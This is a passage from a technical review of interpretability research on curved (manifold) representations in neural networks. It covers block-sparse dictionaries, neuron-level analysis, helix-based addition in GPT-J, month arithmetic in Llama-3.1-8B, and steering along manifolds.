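where the rows of $D_b$ are the directions in the block. An active block counts once towards the limit, however many of its coordinates are in use. This removes the incentive to cut a curve into pieces.

An ordinary SAE also requires activations to be zero or positive, so two perpendicular features can cover only a quarter of a circle. Fel and colleagues report that removing this restriction mattered for all their versions. If coordinates can be negative, one block of size two can cover the whole circle. In the earlier example, two such blocks could replace the sixteen features, and the link between them would be the rotation matrix.

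On artificial data, the blocks recovered known shapes much better than an SAE did, even when the SAE could use its best features for each shape. Blocks trained on two image models, DINOv3 and Stable Diffusion XL, also explained the activations better and described them more compactly. In DINOv3, one block represents arches, and positions within it correspond to parts of the arch, from bottom to top.

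They also returned to the curve detectors in the image model InceptionV1, where individual neurons respond to curves at particular angles. Both the neurons and SAE features divide the angle into ranges, while a single block represents it continuously. The block contains waves that repeat once per full turn, twice, and so on, much like the waves that approximate Haiku's count curve. This explains an old puzzle, because certain neurons that respond to the same curve again after half a turn are picking up the wave that repeats twice.

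Fel and colleagues conclude that most concepts in vision models have more than one dimension. With blocks of size 16, DINOv3's concepts used an average of two to four effective dimensions. But the method may favour this result, because it does not penalise using extra coordinates once a block is active. Training could therefore put two separate concepts into one block if they often occur together. Checking whether a block's dimensions vary independently would help distinguish this from a single concept with several dimensions.

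All published tests of blocks on real networks use image models, so how well they work for language is still unknown. Blocks, like SAEs, describe activations at one point in a network, so researchers would need a version that connects layers, like a transcoder or crosscoder, to use them in attribution graphs. A block narrows down where a curve might be, but researchers still have to work out which variable its coordinates represent.

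### The return to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers proposed the opposite approach, studying the model's own MLP neurons. They divided each neuron into two "neuron poles", its positive activations and its negative activations. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on what one counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

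Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

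Some neurons look confusing only because researchers judge them by the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both a password-cracking tool and a book of the Bible. It promotes "John" in both cases, as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

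*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. At detecting harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search but not classifiers trained on labeled examples.

The main doubt is about scale, because a complete account of what a large model does on a single token would involve a huge number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A graph for one prediction can leave out most of these neurons, as the sparse neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues do.

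This evidence has little bearing on curves. Tigges and colleagues mention manifolds as a unit that researchers might need if individual neurons rarely had identifiable roles. They show that neurons do have such roles, but a neuron can have a clear role and still cover only part of a curve. For example, "responds to curves at this angle" accurately describes a single curve detector in InceptionV1, but a reader who studies each detector separately still faces the complexity tax.

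The character count is also in the residual stream, where it is mostly attention heads that build it and compare it with the line width. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably compress many features into the residual stream but not into their MLP neurons. If so, neurons could be as easy to interpret as their advocates believe, while the residual stream would still require other methods. A graph of neurons would also have the same frozen attention patterns as a graph of features, and would also leave out the rotation.

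Neurons are more promising for the last step of line breaking, where the model decides whether the next word fits. That decision requires a threshold, which MLP neurons can supply. If those neurons divided the comparison into ranges, as MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct do when it compares two numbers, the division would be part of the model, not a side effect of training a dictionary.

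## Does a curved representation reveal the algorithm?

A model that stores a quantity on a curve does not necessarily compute by moving along that curve. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, stores the months on a circle, where adding six months would be half a turn, but the circle alone doesn't show that the model adds this way. A quartz watch also shows the time on a circle, but it keeps time by counting the vibrations of a crystal. The geometry of storage is the arrangement of the vectors for different values, while the geometry of computation is what the model's weights do to those vectors between input and answer.

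Arithmetic is a good test of whether a curved representation reveals the algorithm, because some researchers studying it started from how models represent numbers and others started from attribution graphs.

### Addition as turning clock hands

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began by studying how GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, represents numbers. They ran it on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns in its residual stream after layer 0. The clearest patterns repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the position along the direction of greatest variance also rose almost linearly with the number.

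They combined these patterns into what they call a generalized helix, which approximates the vector for a number $a$ as

$$h(a) \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^T$$

The matrix $C$ contains the directions fitted to the model. The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, so each number has a position on a line and on four circles. The period of 100 was chosen partly because people count in base 10.

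On a circle, one can add two numbers by adding their angles, as if turning a clock hand from the first number by the amount of the second. For 36 + 59, leaving out full turns, this gives:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

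The largest circle would be enough if the model were perfectly precise, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are on opposite sides of the smallest circle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add in this way, which they call the Clock algorithm after earlier work on small transformers. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer.

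"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses the helix by replacing the activations for the first number with the values that the fitted helix predicts. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, and PCA with the same number of components as the helix raised it by 6.13. The circles therefore seem to matter much more than the line. On a task that required multiplying by 1.5, however, PCA did better than the helix, so GPT-J probably represents numbers with some structure that the helix leaves out.

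This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the circles, but it doesn't show how the model turns the hands. Simply adding the vectors for 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10 gives a vector at 270 degrees, halfway between the two, instead of 180. The correct result requires products of the coordinates:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use identities like this one, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. Some one-layer transformers trained on modular addition instead use a "Pizza" algorithm, which starts from half the total angle and then doubles it, so the same circles can support at least two different algorithms. The evidence is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum has less effect on the answer.

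### Comparison with the addition graph

The attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 has separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. In the curved representation, the circle with period 10 carries the same information as the last-digit features, and the line and the circle with period 100 carry the same information as the size features. Ameisen and colleagues also found that some of Haiku's features respond to the 10,000 addition problems much as GPT-J's neurons do.

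The accounts differ on how the model adds the two numbers. In the graph, a lookup feature handles one combination of last digits, such as 6 and 9, while a rotation covers all 100 combinations with a single rule. Both always give the correct last digit, so we can't tell from a model's correct answers which description is closer to what it does.

Some important features in Haiku's graphs don't fit the periodic account because they respond to numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95. After 95 itself, the next numbers that start with 95 are 950 to 959, and then 9,500 to 9,599. These groups don't recur at regular intervals, so a few waves with fixed periods can't pick them out. Other, weaker features in Haiku are roughly periodic but hard to interpret, and may be side effects of dividing circles into sparse features. The two studies also examined different models, so some of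 the disagreement may reflect a real difference between the models.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) gives a third account. It examines sums of several numbers and finds that activations cluster by digit but also vary continuously with the amount carried over from the column to the right. It attributes off-by-one errors to noise that pushes this amount across a threshold. A check based on this idea can detect and correct some of the errors as the model writes its answer, which is a more practical test of the account than fitting a shape to the activations.

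### Six months after August

The months are the clearest case of a curve that suggests the wrong algorithm. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, instead of rotating August by half a turn.

The model's errors are a first clue, because they evidently depend on where the year starts, and a circle has no start. On a circle, moving forward three months is no harder from November than from January. But Llama answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, and only 55% when it was higher. Its accuracy was 68% for sums in the second year and 31% for sums in the third.

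Feucht and colleagues then looked for where the addition happens. They trained small subspaces so that swapping their contents between two prompts would change one variable, such as the starting month, without changing the others. Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last token, they could swap the starting month or the number of months separately. Just after it, they could no longer do this cleanly, but they could swap the answer. They found the same pattern for weekdays, times on a 24-hour clock and ordinary addition. Yet with probes, they couldn't reliably find the circle of months for the answer at this position until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined its inputs.

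Swaps between different tasks are the best evidence that the result in layer 18 is an ordinary number:

- When the researchers transferred the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". This kind of transfer worked at least 40% of the time for all three cyclic tasks, and for months it was about as accurate as the model normally is.
- When they transferred the result for "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of such transfers from months gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100.

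The second swap separates 3 from 15, although both mean March. It also reveals the correct sum for 63% of the questions that Llama gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October". In those cases, the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month (30 to June in this example).

Trained subspaces can exaggerate an effect, as *Whose Effect Is It?* found for grammatical tasks. That is less of a concern here because the researchers trained the subspaces on each task separately, so the training never rewarded producing the number 14 in response to a question about months.

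### The circles that do the adding

Geometry still matters in this mechanism, but the relevant circles represent numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition to find circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They used the same probes to change the sum in the other tasks. For "four months after March", for example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, such changes moved the answer to the intended month, weekday or hour.

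The circles may be only part of the explanation, because the researchers had to make them ten times larger than normal, and the intervention had uneven results on single prompts. It mostly worked for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which presents the same work to a wider audience, acknowledges that the account is incomplete for this reason.

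The evidence from individual neurons is stronger. Among the neurons in the layer 18 MLP, the researchers selected those whose output weights overlap most with the subspace for the answer to an addition problem. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, met their threshold, which they chose by eye. They then removed either these neurons or all the others in the layer:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons | Guessing |
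|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to addition, but accuracy without them is still well above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute. With only these neurons, most of the new errors came from adding two large numbers. The researchers suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

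The neurons form groups, one for each period. A neuron in the group for 5 responds in a pattern that repeats whenever the sum rises by 5, and it writes into the plane of the circle with period 5. The group's outputs add up to an arrow that points to the correct remainder. For 6 + 8, the arrows point to 0 on the circle for 2, 4 on the circle for 5 and 4 on the circle for 10. These positions also fit 4 and 24, which would mean April and December, so the model needs a larger circle or some other information about size to distinguish 14 from those sums.

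Two neurons distinguish odd from even sums. When the researchers removed only these two, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours. This supports the idea that the small circles help separate the correct month from nearby ones, which the large circles alone would not clearly distinguish.

Llama's neurons can also multiply, which rotation requires. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mainly on the starting value and the other on the number of steps. Feucht and colleagues think this helps the model combine the two. For ordinary addition, though, all the neurons mix both numbers in both sums.

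The account is least consistent for weekdays, because it is unclear which number the model assigns to each day. The swaps worked best with Monday as 5, but the changes to the circles worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers don't claim to understand this. They also didn't study how the model converts 14 to February, the step where many of its errors arise. The circle of months may be involved, since it appears at the last token a few layers later. They tested only one model, and only on questions that count forwards.

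These findings and those of Engels and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Engels and colleagues changed the answers of a closely related model by intervening on its circles of months and weekdays. If the model reads its starting month from the circle, moving the activation from August to March will change the answer, whatever method the model then uses to add.

### What steering along a curve can show

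The same caution applies to steering. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared two ways of moving an activation in Llama-3.1-8B from one answer to another. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

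When steering follows the curve from Monday to Friday, the probability passes from each day to the next. Steering along a straight line cuts through the inside of the circle, and the probability jumps between days that aren't neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows that the model may even favour tokens that aren't weekdays along the way. The reason is easiest to see for two opposite points on a circle, because the line between them passes through the centre, which is equally far from every day.

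Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each path took the model's output probabilities from those it produces without intervention:

| Task | Along the curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backwards from the output, searching for activations that would make it change naturally. The fitted curve matched the resulting paths better than a straight line did, though far from perfectly. For ages, the curve explained 47% of the variance in the path, compared with 24% for the line.

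This is good evidence that the later layers respond to positions on the curve in an orderly way, and it gives a practical reason to steer along the curve. But it isn't evidence that the model reached its answer by moving along the curve. Feucht and colleagues located the addition ten layers before layer 28, in the same model and for the same kinds of weekday and month questions. By layer 28, the model has nearly finished working out the answer. Each of the 50 steps is also a separate intervention, while a normal run produces only one activation at that position.

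The smooth transitions may partly result from averaging each path over 16 prompts. If the answer switched abruptly on every prompt but at slightly different points, the average would still change gradually. Gupta and colleagues did find abrupt changes when they moved activations around the weekday circle at an early layer of the same model.

An experiment in *Curveball Steering* (2026) shows that curved steering can work better than straight-line steering even when there is no algorithm to discover. The experiment uses two groups of artificial points on a surface with adjustable curvature. Steering along the surface works better because steering in a straight line moves the points off it, and the advantage grows with the curvature.

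### Examining the weights

The evidence for line breaking is stronger because Gurnee and colleagues also examined the weights that act on the curves, and found that a boundary head's QK weights align the curves with an offset. The equivalent for months would be a set of weights that rotates the circle of months by the number of months in the question. Feucht and colleagues instead found neurons, at the layer where Llama does the addition, whose output weights lie in the planes of the number circles. This evidence is nearly as strong as that for line breaking, and stronger than the evidence for GPT-J, where researchers know which layers build the helix for the sum but not how.

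Even for line breaking, only some of the steps meet this standard. The researchers used average activations, not weights, to derive the plane that separates words that fit on the line from words that don't.
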